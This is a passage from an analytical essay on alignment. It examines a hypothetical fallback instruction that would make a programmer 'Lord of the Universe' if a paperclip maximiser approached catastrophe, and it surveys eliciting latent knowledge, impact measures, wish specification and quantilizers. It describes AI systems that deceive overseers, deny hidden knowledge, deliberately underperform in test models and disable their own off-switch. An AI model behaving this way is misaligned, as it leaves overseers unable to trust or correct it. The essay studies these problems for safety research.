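If the world does push learners towards shared concepts, separately trained networks should develop similar internal representations. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis: as models grow and improve, their internal representations approach a common picture of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested this by measuring whether different models place similar items close together.

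In a simple version of the measurement, researchers take a photograph of a paperclip and list the ten items that each of two models places nearest to it. If seven items are on both lists, the overlap is 0.7. They repeat this for many items and average the overlaps. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items, including the distances between them.

The result depends on how similarity is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) adjusted the similarity scores to remove what would arise by chance. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models and combining scores across layers had inflated the earlier results. After the correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger models remained for measures of which items are nearest neighbours, but it largely disappeared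 for measures of the whole arrangement, which also reflect the distances between items.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that the correction can remove the wider trend when researchers apply it to the best score over many layers. Whether the whole arrangement converges therefore remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and extends it to the human brain, but concedes that nobody agrees on what the models are converging to.

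*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about what similarity between models means. It compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), scoring how similar their whole internal arrangements were. Untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864, while trained models scored only 0.612. Much of the resemblance therefore came from the models' common design rather than from anything they had learned about the world. The trained models resembled each other mostly in how they take in their input, and the resemblance was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

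This evidence supports a modest form of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Neighbour measures show, even after correction, that separately trained networks group many things alike. But a fallback needs a concept with a definite boundary, and knowing which things a model groups together doesn't determine that boundary. Two models can both place paperclips next to staples and drawing pins, yet classify a molecular clip differently if neither was tested on one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection, that measured alignment doesn't settle what a representation is about. If two networks both respond to paperclips and to pictures of paperclips, they agree perfectly, but their shared concept could be either "paperclip" or "paperclip or picture of one".

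The trigger also requires the AI to predict what will happen if it carries out its plan. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) points out that researchers have tested the hypothesis on vision and language but have hardly explored it for models that predict the results of actions.

### A concept good enough to recognise, or good enough to pursue

If researchers found the part of a trained network that responds to paperclips, the programmer could connect her goal to it instead of writing a definition. Whether this would work depends on how accurate the concept has to be.

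Suppose the network judges 10 million possible objects correctly 99.99% of the time. It makes 1,000 mistakes, and perhaps 500 of those are objects it wrongly accepts as paperclips. An object picked at random has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being one of those 500, which is accurate enough for sorting stationery. But if one of the 500 takes fewer resources to make than any real paperclip, an optimiser will make only that object. The error rate on ordinary objects is therefore a poor guide to what the system would produce.

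A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, concludes that an approximate version of human values is almost never good enough to optimise. It bases this on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once somebody aims at it. The argument applies to a system that optimises as hard as it can. Soares describes an alternative, a "limited optimization" system that optimises less hard, as a promising line of research. An imperfect concept of a paperclip might be good enough for such a system.

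The system would pursue the fallback instruction's outcome, so it would search hard for ways to satisfy its learned concept of "Lord of the Universe" and could exploit any error in that concept. A learned concept is more likely to work for the trigger, which only has to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, as long as the system gains nothing from a wrong answer. But a system whose main goal is making paperclips would gain from a wrong "false", because a "true" would end its paperclip production.

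## How would the AI tell that the trigger condition holds?

Even with a reliable concept of "paperclip", the programmer still has to specify most of the trigger. The condition is "you are about to turn everything into paperclips", and each part of it leaves something undefined.

To tell whether it is "about to" turn the world into paperclips, the AI has to forecast its own conduct. Observing the planet isn't enough, because it will still look normal when the fallback should take over. The AI has to run its world model forward through its own later decisions, which depend on the trigger. If the trigger function returns "true", the fallback takes over and the world doesn't become paperclips, so the forecast was wrong. Returning "false" is also wrong, because the AI then carries on and the world does become paperclips. The programmer can break this circle by asking what would happen if the main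 goal stayed in control, but the AI then has to predict a future that may never happen.

She also has to decide how far ahead the forecast should extend. When the AI orders its first tonne of wire, its plan looks the same as an ordinary stationery company's. Once it has sent self-copying factories across the planet, a change of goal may come too late to stop them. The latest point at which the trigger is useful depends on how long the outcome takes to bring about, so she can't set the timing without knowing something about the outcome.

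"Everything" needs a threshold, because the literal condition can't hold while the machines that make the clips still exist. If she sets the threshold at 1% of the Earth's mass, the system could convert all the land people live on and the trigger function would still return "false", because the crust makes up less than 1% of that mass.

A trigger that mentions only paperclips would not cover staples, drawing pins or any other worthless result. It might not even cover a paperclip maximizer, which could spend its first century turning the planet into mines, factories and spacecraft that would make the clips later.

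### A probability and a threshold

A forecast is uncertain, so the trigger has to compare a probability with a cut-off. The function returns "true" if

P(C | G) > t

where C is the catastrophe, G is the condition that the main goal stays in control, and t is the threshold.

Somebody or something has to compute P(C | G). The AI's own world model has the best information about the AI's plans, but the AI gains from a low estimate. A separate monitoring program need not have that incentive. But the monitor would have to be about as capable as the AI to foresee its plans equally well, and the programmer would then have to worry about the monitor's goals too. People could make the estimate, but they are slow and see only the part of a plan they can follow.

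The threshold depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, M the cost of missing a real one and F the cost of a false alarm, and count correct decisions as free. Staying with the main goal has an expected cost of p × M, and switching to the fallback has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Switching is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, t should be 0.5. If a missed catastrophe is 99 times worse than a false alarm, t should be 0.01. The programmer might not mind a false alarm, since it would put her in charge of the universe. F would then be zero, and she would set t at 0. Her neighbours would choose a much higher number. Setting even this one number therefore requires a judgement about how good or bad certain futures are, and about whose opinion counts.

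### False alarms and missed alarms

An invented example shows how accurate the trigger would have to be. Suppose it gives a false alarm on one harmless decision in a million, and the AI makes a billion decisions. That comes to

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 false alarms

and each of them hands the universe to one person. In practice the first would be enough. At 1,000 decisions a second, it would arrive after about 17 minutes on average.

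The programmer can make the trigger stricter, but then it misses more real catastrophes. Suppose, again for illustration, that the system gives every plan a danger score. Scores for harmless plans follow a bell curve around 0 and scores for catastrophic plans follow one around 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. Moving the cut-off score then gives these results:

| False alarms per harmless decision | Expected false alarms in a billion decisions | Catastrophic plans missed |
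|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 1,000,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 11% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | 76% |

The strictest setting probably prevents an accidental Lord, but it lets three out of four catastrophes go ahead. With the middle setting, if one of the billion decisions is catastrophic, fewer than one alarm in a thousand is genuine.

A better detector would ease the trade-off between false alarms and missed catastrophic plans. If the scores for catastrophic plans centred on 12, the strictest setting would miss fewer than one in a million of them. But it is hard to find out whether a detector is that good. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100 billion, the programmer would need about 300 billion harmless test decisions without an alarm. She can't measure how often the detector misses real catastrophic plans, because there are none to test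 it on. Errors also cluster, so a system that misreads one large order of steel will probably misread the next, and a long run of tests without an alarm may only mean that the tests never included that kind of order.

### Telling bad changes from good ones

A programmer who worries about an AI covering the planet with paperclips would also object to staples, so she will want a trigger for any catastrophe of this kind. She could list worthless objects, but the list would never be complete. She could instead use a general physical description, such as "one kind of object covers most of the land". That description misses a planet buried under a billion kinds of junk, and it fits a planet that people have chosen to cover with forest.

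Any purely physical description has the same problem. Two AIs might each cover a desert with solar panels, one because the people nearby asked for electricity and the other to power a clip factory that will eventually replace those people. The two deserts may be identical on the day the last panel goes up. To treat them differently, the trigger has to take account of what the panels are for, what will follow and whether people would accept it. A trigger for all such catastrophes must therefore already distinguish bad transformations of the world from good ones, which is much of the work the programmer hoped to avoid by writing a fallback.

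The person writing the instruction might try to define a catastrophe with a rough rule and a list of exceptions. For example, converting a tenth of the land is a catastrophe unless people voted for it or the conversion is a flood defence, among other exceptions. But a vote doesn't count if the AI threatened the voters or misled them about what they were voting for.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this difficulty the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). A rule saying that a rowboat can take people across a river needs the qualification that the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. However many conditions the rule includes, someone can think of another. McCarthy illustrates this with the puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a boat that holds two. He imagines someone who proposes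 using a bridge half a mile upstream, because the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one. When the bridge is ruled out, the person proposes a helicopter, and when told the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

McCarthy's remedy was a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. If a program knows certain facts about a property, it may conjecture that the only things with the property are those that the facts require to have it. He wrote this as

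A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

Here A is the set of facts the program has, P is the property, and Φ is any candidate for a narrower version of P. The formula means that if the narrower version fits all those facts, P covers nothing beyond it. So if the facts include only a vote and a flood defence as acceptable excuses, the program concludes that there are no others. It withdraws that conclusion if a third is added to its facts.

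For the trigger, the result depends on which default the programmer writes into the rule. If the rule treats large conversions as catastrophic unless something excuses them, the AI raises a false alarm whenever there is a good excuse that nobody mentioned. If the rule treats them as harmless unless something is wrong with them, the AI misses any problem that nobody mentioned. McCarthy noted that outside puzzles the result is only a conjecture, and that a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on it. The fallback leaves little room for error, because someone made Lord of the Universe by mistake may not agree to step down when the program discovers the mistake.

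He also denied that probabilities would remove the problem. People settle on the ordinary reading of the puzzle before they think of bridges or sea monsters, let alone estimate their chances. A modern learned model weakens this objection, because after training it can estimate the chances of many cases that no programmer listed. But a probability of C is useful only once C has a meaning, which includes its exceptions.

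The trigger may need much less than a full account of good and bad. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, suggest that a powerful AI may need to answer only narrow questions that people already understand and that have clear answers, such as whether people are really safe or merely look safe on camera. Borderline cases matter less than one might expect, because if it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong. People can answer harder questions about what a good future contains later, when they have had time to think.

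A trigger based on human safety would cover paperclips, staples and mines with one fairly simple concept, so the argument about the solar panels doesn't prove that a trigger needs a complete theory of value. But it would still miss some cases. In one that Christiano and colleagues describe, a man watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant paperclip maximizer, and five years later he decides to devote his life to making paperclips. He is alive, healthy and happy throughout. They hope to handle such manipulation separately by comparing many possible futures that looked equally good to him beforehand and noticing that he ends up loving paperclips in hardly any of them.

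Treating doubtful cases as dangerous also has more serious consequences here than in their proposal, where the AI drops a doubtful plan and picks another. Under the fallback, a doubtful plan makes the programmer Lord of the Universe.

### Getting the AI to report what it knows

Even if the programmer settles for the narrow question, she needs an honest answer from the system that knows most about it. The Alignment Research Center's report calls the problem of getting one "eliciting latent knowledge". Latent knowledge is information that a model uses but doesn't reveal in its output.

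Its main example is a building called the SmartVault, where an AI guards a diamond. A predictor takes recent camera pictures and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted pictures look, and the system searches for actions that lead to pictures they would approve. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake and leave with it, and the camera would show what looks like a diamond in both cases.

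The predictor seems to have the information people need, since it could hardly predict the pictures from a doctored camera without representing the doctoring. So the designers add a reporter, another part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated cases.

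Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's representation of what is happening into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer. When a fake replaces the diamond, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

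The training data may not distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Suppose people have judged all 10,000 training videos correctly. Both reporters then match every label, because what a person would conclude is also true. If people misjudge three of the videos, the human simulator copies the mistakes and still matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,997. Labelling errors therefore push training towards the human simulator. If there are no errors, the network's inductive bias determines which reporter training produces.

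The report considers several ways of improving the data and describes how each could fail. Someone could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the videos using their knowledge of what really happened. That would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who has thought of every trick a person could devise. AI assistants could teach people more science so that their labels cover more tricks, but the vault's AI might still use some fact about transistors that even these people don't understand. Finally, people could adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, which brings back the problem of ontology identification.

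Researchers using this method look for the worst case and drop a strategy once they can describe one plausible way for it to fail. The counterexamples therefore show that training *could* produce a human simulator, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues write that they don't know which reporter ordinary training would produce.

If the function that computes P(C | G) for the fallback works like a human simulator, it returns a low probability whenever the AI's plan would leave people looking at pictures of offices and trees. It would pass every staged test that the programmers understood but fail on a plan that deceived them. Even a direct translator would have to answer a question about a future in which the main goal stays in control. Christiano and colleagues aren't sure that designers can reasonably ask for such conditional answers. They think it plausible only because any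 system that plans far ahead must consider these possibilities in some form.

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center hoped for significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. In a follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, it was still looking for a way to tell whether a predicted diamond stays in the vault or only appears to. Since then, much of the work has moved from thought experiments to language models.

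In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers then tested ways for an auditor to discover the secret. The most effective was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which often led it to reveal what it had denied. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that training without human labels matched or beat training with them on a range of tasks. Without those labels there are no human mistakes to copy, which removes one pressure on a model to become a human simulator. But researchers can score such methods only on questions whose answers they can get another way.

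*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that, because of recent evidence, the gap between what models know and what they report is now an empirical question. It proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, then asking the model, when it is used, to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. The worry about the two reporters remains, because the method relies on the model extending a pattern beyond any evaluator that people can supply.

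Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues still called this a key problem in AI safety in October 2026, in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. To test elicitation methods, they build models that deliberately underperform when they judge that the overseer doesn't know the answer, and cooperate otherwise. The strongest one resists elicitation substantially better than earlier test models without losing its hidden knowledge, so a method that worked on those may not work on it. In all these experiments the researchers chose the hidden knowledge or could check it, but nobody would have such an answer key for a plan that no human understands.

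### Triggering on large impact

The programmer could try to avoid relying on value concepts or honest reports about human safety by using a trigger that responds to any very large change. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, uses "side effect" to mean an impact that the objective doesn't require, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. She told AXRP (2021) that one can see turning the Earth into paperclips as a side effect of making as many paperclips as possible. She called research on limiting side effects "minimalistic value alignment", because "low impact" might be easier to specify than everything people want.

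Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a measure called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which it doesn't pursue. For each extra goal i, the agent estimates Q_i(s, a), the total reward it could collect for that goal if it took action a in situation s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. It compares this with the value of doing nothing, written ∅:

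PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the agent's ordinary reward, and λ sets how cautious it should be. Breaking or seizing things should change how well the agent could pursue almost any goal, so the penalty can detect a large impact without a list of valuable things.

In a made-up case, an agent has three extra goals: cleaning floors, growing vegetables and building bridges. If the agent does nothing, each is worth 10, so the scale is 30. Buying a box of wire lowers the value for vegetables to 9.5, which gives a penalty of 0.5 and a ratio of about 0.02. Clearing a village for a factory changes the three values to 4, 1 and 22, so the penalty is 6 + 9 + 12 = 27 and the ratio is 0.9. If both actions earn a reward of 1 and λ is 0.67, buying the wire scores 0.99 and clearing the village scores 0.40. Turner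 and colleagues use the penalty to discourage actions. A programmer could turn it into a trigger by having the function return "true" whenever the ratio exceeds 0.5.

They tested the method in five small grid games. In Options, the agent should reach a goal without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. In Damage, it should avoid bumping into a person, and in Correction, it should leave its own off-switch alone. Offset checks whether the agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts the vase back, and Interference checks whether it blocks a pallet already on its way to someone.

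| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Compares with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Compares with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Penalises only decreases | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Ordinary agent, no penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

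The extra goals were random, and in a simpler version of the method as few as five were enough to make the agent cautious. This was surprising, but the worlds were tiny, and every agent in the table except the ordinary one planned with a perfect model of its world. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) judges that impact measures still apply only to fairly simple environments such as these grids, partly because they require the agent to observe the state of its world.

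The table also shows how much the choice of baseline matters, meaning the situation the agent compares its actions with. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent counts changes it didn't cause, so a trigger of this kind might return "true" after an earthquake. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo the good it has done. It collects its reward for saving the vase and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent hadn't acted.

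The full method compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. This deals with the vase but can make a slow disaster look small. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent disables its off-switch one step before it needs to. A comparison over a single step gives a penalty of 1, because the agent could still have disabled the switch on the next step. Comparing with actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ sets how much later rewards count. With the value they used, 0.996, the penalty is 250. They therefore had the agent look several steps ahead, but an AI could still convert a thousandth of the land with each decision, staying far below the threshold every time, until no land was left after a thousand decisions.

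Krakovna also pointed out that the meaning of "doing nothing" is much less clear in the real world than in a grid game. For an AI that runs a power grid, for instance, doing nothing could mean keeping the last settings or switching everything off.

Even with a perfect baseline, good changes can be as large as bad ones. A cure for a common disease alters how long people live, what hospitals do and which goals almost everybody can achieve. An impact trigger that is activated by the paperclip factory would probably be activated by the cure too, and the AI would then make the programmer Lord of the Universe. She could make the trigger count only losses of ability, since a cure mostly brings gains. But the agent that penalised only decreases failed the off-switch test, because avoiding shutdown keeps its abilities higher than they would otherwise be.

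Krakovna thought an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, a point she credited to the researcher Rohin Shah. Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked about a butterfly whose wings change the world's weather a year later, and about someone who deliberately steers a hurricane into a city. The main difference seems to be that people care about the hurricane. Krakovna suggested building preferences into the measure, for example by weighting some options more than others. She wasn't certain this would be easier than teaching the AI human values in general, though it might make the goal easier for people to inspect.

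*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) improves the method by replacing the fixed λ with one that adjusts as the system runs, and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Such a limit suits mistakes that a system can make repeatedly and learn from, but it offers less protection when the first mistake gives one person control of everything.

An impact trigger works better for an AI with a small job. A system that orders stationery has no reason to transform the world, so any huge impact is a sign that something has gone wrong. The programmer could then set a low threshold, accepting that this rules out large benefits such as curing diseases. Her chosen outcome would still cause a problem, because making someone Lord of the Universe is itself an enormous change. If the trigger stayed active after the switch, it would return "true" again as soon as the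 AI began to carry out the fallback.

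## Would "make me Lord of the Universe" produce what the speaker meant?

If the trigger returns "true" at exactly the right moment, the system then chooses its actions by U_lord, its yes-or-no test of whether the programmer is Lord of the Universe. She still has to specify which futures pass the test, and every short definition she might write accepts some future she would hate.

### Four readings of "Lord of the Universe"

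The speaker could treat "Lord of the Universe" as a title. The system then has to make the official records show that title beside her name, and it can print a certificate in a second. But an optimiser with a yes-or-no goal keeps acting after that, because it compares actions by their probability of success and somebody might later revoke the title. If killing everyone who could revoke it raises the probability from 0.99 to 0.999, the system kills them.

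Obedience from everyone sounds closer to what a lord has. She might write the condition as "every other living person carries out every order she gives". This is true if no one else is alive. It is also true if she never gives an order, so the system could satisfy it by leaving her unable to speak or write. She could also require that at least a billion other people be alive and that she give at least one order a day. Those people would then carry out "drop dead" and anything else she phrases as an order.

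If lordship means physical control, the system can ignore other people. It fills the galaxy with machines that move matter and connects them to a control panel. The speaker can now move planets, but she doesn't know what most of the levers do, and pulling the wrong one could boil an ocean. Her control would also end if she died, so the system seals her in a room where nothing can hurt her.

She may mean a life that she would enjoy and endorse. This reading is probably closest to what she has in mind, although it doesn't mention ruling. If U_lord measures enjoyment, the system can stimulate her brain and leave everything else unchanged. The essay *Value is Complex and Fragile* describes such a mind, which constantly feels that it has made an important discovery or helped a friend but has done neither. Requiring her to endorse the life helps only if U_lord also specifies when she must endorse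 it and in what condition. A system that can predict her reactions could talk her into approving almost anything, much as the paperclip maximizer's advertisement persuaded the man in Christiano and colleagues' example.

These readings differ partly because people usually want power for the sake of something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a small model to show how badly a system can go wrong when its reward function confuses means with ends. In the model, an agent receives 0 in a common state, −1 at an "instrumental goal" that is useful only as a means, and a large reward M at the "terminal goal", which is what the designer wants. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent returns to the common state for a very long time.

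Suppose M is 1,000 and that long stretch lasts 100,000 steps. Pursuing the terminal goal then earns about 0.01 per step on average. If the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20, the agent stays there forever because it earns 50 per step. Under the correct rewards, it loses 1 at every step. In the same way, a U_lord that rewards power could keep the system defending the programmer's power forever, without ever giving her the life she wanted the power for.

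### What counts as "me"

Even if the data in `me` picks out the right woman when the fallback takes over, the system still has to work out which later things count as her, because it is about to change her circumstances more than anyone's have ever changed.

If "me" means the speaker's body, the system could make her Lord of the Universe while keeping her in a permanent coma. If it means her memories and personality, an accurate software copy would qualify. The copy would be easier to protect and to please than a living body, so the system might put the copy in charge and leave the speaker's own position unchanged. If she insisted on a conscious human being who is physically continuous with her, the system could still give her a mild sedative so that she never issues a risky order, or adjust her brain until she likes whatever it does. If it makes the changes gradually, there may be no clear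 point at which she stops being the same person.

Contributors to the Open-Source Wish Project tried to close such gaps by drafting wishes without loopholes. Version 1.1 of their wish for immortality, quoted in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), asks for a normal version of "my current body containing my current mental state", with no illness that causes disability for more than ten days in a row or fifteen days in any year. But if the wish were granted literally, the speaker's mental state could never change, so she could never form another memory.

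### The Outcome Pump

In his essay, Yudkowsky explains why he thought the project was futile. He asks you to imagine that you use a wheelchair and your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. You can't go in, but you have a device called an Outcome Pump. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. It isn't conscious and doesn't understand English. If you specify heads and flip a coin, you will see heads, because time resets after every tails. If you specify an outcome that is too improbable, the machine breaks down before producing it.

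The Pump can also make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. If a reset has a 99% chance of following heads and a 1% chance of following tails, a fair coin becomes 99 times as likely to end up tails as heads. You can therefore ask for as much of something as possible by making a reset less likely the more of it there is.

You have to enter your wish with the Pump's scanners and pattern-matching tools. You hold up a photograph of your mother's head and shoulders, and the Pump finds the match. You extend the selection to everything physically connected to it, to cover her whole body. Then you make a reset less likely the farther she is from the centre of the building. You shout "Get my mother out of the building!" for luck and press Enter.

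The gas main explodes, destroying the building and throwing your mother's body high into the air, so its distance from the centre rises very quickly. The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and every wish includes a near-certain reset if you press it. This makes futures in which you press the button extremely unlikely, but it doesn't make you any happier with the rest, including one in which a burning beam falls on you as you reach for it.

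If you add a rule against scattering the building over a large volume, your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. *Value is Complex and Fragile* then gives a far more careful wish, that within ten minutes your mother must be sitting comfortably in the chair beside you, with no physical or mental damage. Thirteen firemen rush in and one brings her out safely, but the other twelve are left dead or crippled.

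Yudkowsky argues that you can't finish this list of patches, because you don't store your objections as a list. Nobody has a ready-made belief that blowing up a building with their mother inside is a bad idea. You imagine the explosion, see that she would die, and reject it. To write the wish out in full, you would have to write down how you judge every possible course of events. Those judgments draw on many values at once. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though you would rather the dog lived. You might hesitate if saving her meant the death of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every copy of a fugue by Bach. He also asks whether it would count as saving her if only her head survived, frozen.

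He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He divides genies into three kinds. Some are too weak or stupid to do much damage. Some are powerful but don't share your values, and no wish to them is safe. Others are powerful and safe because they share all the standards by which you would judge the result, and you can tell them to do what you should wish for. That instruction is close to coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In a note added in 2024, he stressed that the essay is about how much information human values contain, not what an AI could understand.

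He measures that information by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. Since a brain is finite, some finite program would reproduce all of a person's judgements, but he expects it to be long. *Value is Complex and Fragile* adds that omitting even one value can be disastrous. A mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

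People get by with incomplete requests every day, so the story doesn't prove that every wish needs a complete morality. The same essay tells of a man who asked an assistant for a bicycle he could buy that day. She sent him lists of bicycles for sale around the world, then expensive ones, then children's ones, and then ones that needed repair. This was annoying, but he only had to send another message to correct her, because she had done nothing irreversible. The programmer's request is more dangerous because a powerful system will act on it before she can see the result, and because ruling the universe involves nearly everything she cares about.

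### The cost of leaving out one good

A short calculation shows how much an omitted value can cost. Suppose the programmer cares about three goods, x, y and z, and has 9 units of resources to divide among them. More of each good is better, but each extra unit adds less than the one before:

V = √x + √y + √z

Equal shares of 3 are best and give V = 3 × √3 ≈ 5.20. Now suppose she forgets z and tells the system to maximise √x + √y. It takes everything away from z and divides the budget between the other two:

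V = √4.5 + √4.5 + √0 ≈ 4.24

She loses about 18% of the best possible value, though the loss may not show at first. If the world starts with 1, 1 and 7 units, V is about 4.65. As the system moves resources from z to the other two, V climbs to 5.20, then falls to 4.24, below where it began. The system's own score rises throughout.

The loss is limited here because having none of z is merely disappointing. If z is something like breathable air, logarithms describe the situation better:

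V = ln x + ln y + ln z

With equal shares, V is now about 3.30. It falls to about −3.90 when z is a thousandth of a unit, and to about −10.81 when z is a millionth. As z approaches zero, V falls without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result of this kind. Their model makes the following assumptions.

- L attributes describe everything about the world that a person cares about, and her utility U rises continuously with each of them.
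- A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states s of the world are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so more of anything uses up some of what is available. Each attribute k has a lowest possible value, b_k.
- A robot has a proxy utility function that rises with each of J attributes, where J is smaller than L. The proxy doesn't depend on the rest.
- The robot keeps improving the proxy until it reaches the maximum, or without end if there is no maximum.

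Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little to increase an attribute that the proxy includes.

That need not be a disaster, since the lowest value might be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which it is a disaster. For every utility level u, however low, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If this condition holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy by any method eventually brings the person's utility down to u or below. The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, the robot can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while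 the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. It holds if utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, each attribute always costs at least some minimum amount, and each attribute's benefit relative to its cost shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The logarithm example fits the theorem if the attributes are ln x, ln y and ln z, since a logarithm can fall without limit. The square-root example doesn't fit, because √z can't go below zero.

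Their illustration is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two into the proxy. True utility rises for a while and then drops below its starting point, and the same happens with any other pair.

The theorem is limited as evidence about the fallback instruction. Its model assumes that every attribute uses up resources, so it leaves out goods that support one another. A billion obedient subjects need food, so a system that maximises obedience would have to keep farms running even if U_lord doesn't mention them. The model also assumes a proxy that can always go higher. U_lord is either 0 or 1, but the system maximises the *probability* of lordship, which it can nearly always raise a little by devoting more resources to guards, spare parts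 and surveillance. It would take those resources from whatever U_lord leaves out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe remedies. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute exactly as it was, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain, but they concede that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. Alternatively, a person can regularly update the proxy so that it always covers what currently matters most to her. They can guarantee an improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to the time between updates. If the robot may waste resources, the best guaranteed result is no change, which she gets by switching it off immediately. The fallback would start in a system powerful enough to convert a planet, so she would have little reason to expect slow changes.

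### When an ordinary outcome is more likely

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that an Outcome Pump would usually produce a normal rescue. The Pump doesn't search for the highest score. It only makes some futures more likely than they were, so their original probabilities still count:

P(future with the Pump) ∝ P(future without it) × P(no reset | future)

Suppose that without the Pump, a normal rescue has a probability of 1 in 10, and an explosion that hurls your mother out has a probability of 1 in a million. Suppose also that the Pump is 100 times more likely to keep the future with the explosion, because the explosion carries her further. The rescue is still 1,000 times more likely than the explosion. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if the Pump is more than 100,000 times more likely to keep it.

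The reader also suggested a better wish, that your mother should be more than 100 metres away in twenty minutes. Many ordinary futures satisfy this. If the time limit were five seconds, almost all the futures that satisfied it would be violent. Other readers doubted that the Pump's ordinary futures would be the more probable ones, since small physical disturbances might make strange events more likely than a fire engine arriving promptly. They couldn't settle this, because the essay doesn't explain where the Pump's randomness comes from.

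I think the objection succeeds against the claim that *no* wish is safe, at least for a device that only shifts probabilities.

The reader concluded that only wishes with a very low prior probability are unsafe. That doesn't help the programmer much, though, because few things are less probable than one person becoming Lord of the Universe. Any future in which that happens will be a strange one.

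### Quantilizers

AI designers can use the same idea deliberately. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works on limiting how hard a system optimises, as a way to reduce the harm from a badly specified goal. One of them, a 2016 paper by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the quantilizer.

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution γ over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random, in proportion to γ, from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1%. With q = 1, it imitates people, and as q approaches 0, it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

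Its safety guarantee follows from one fact. Discarding the other actions can make any remaining action at most 1/q times more likely than before. So for any cost c(a) that is never negative, including costs the designer never thought of,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

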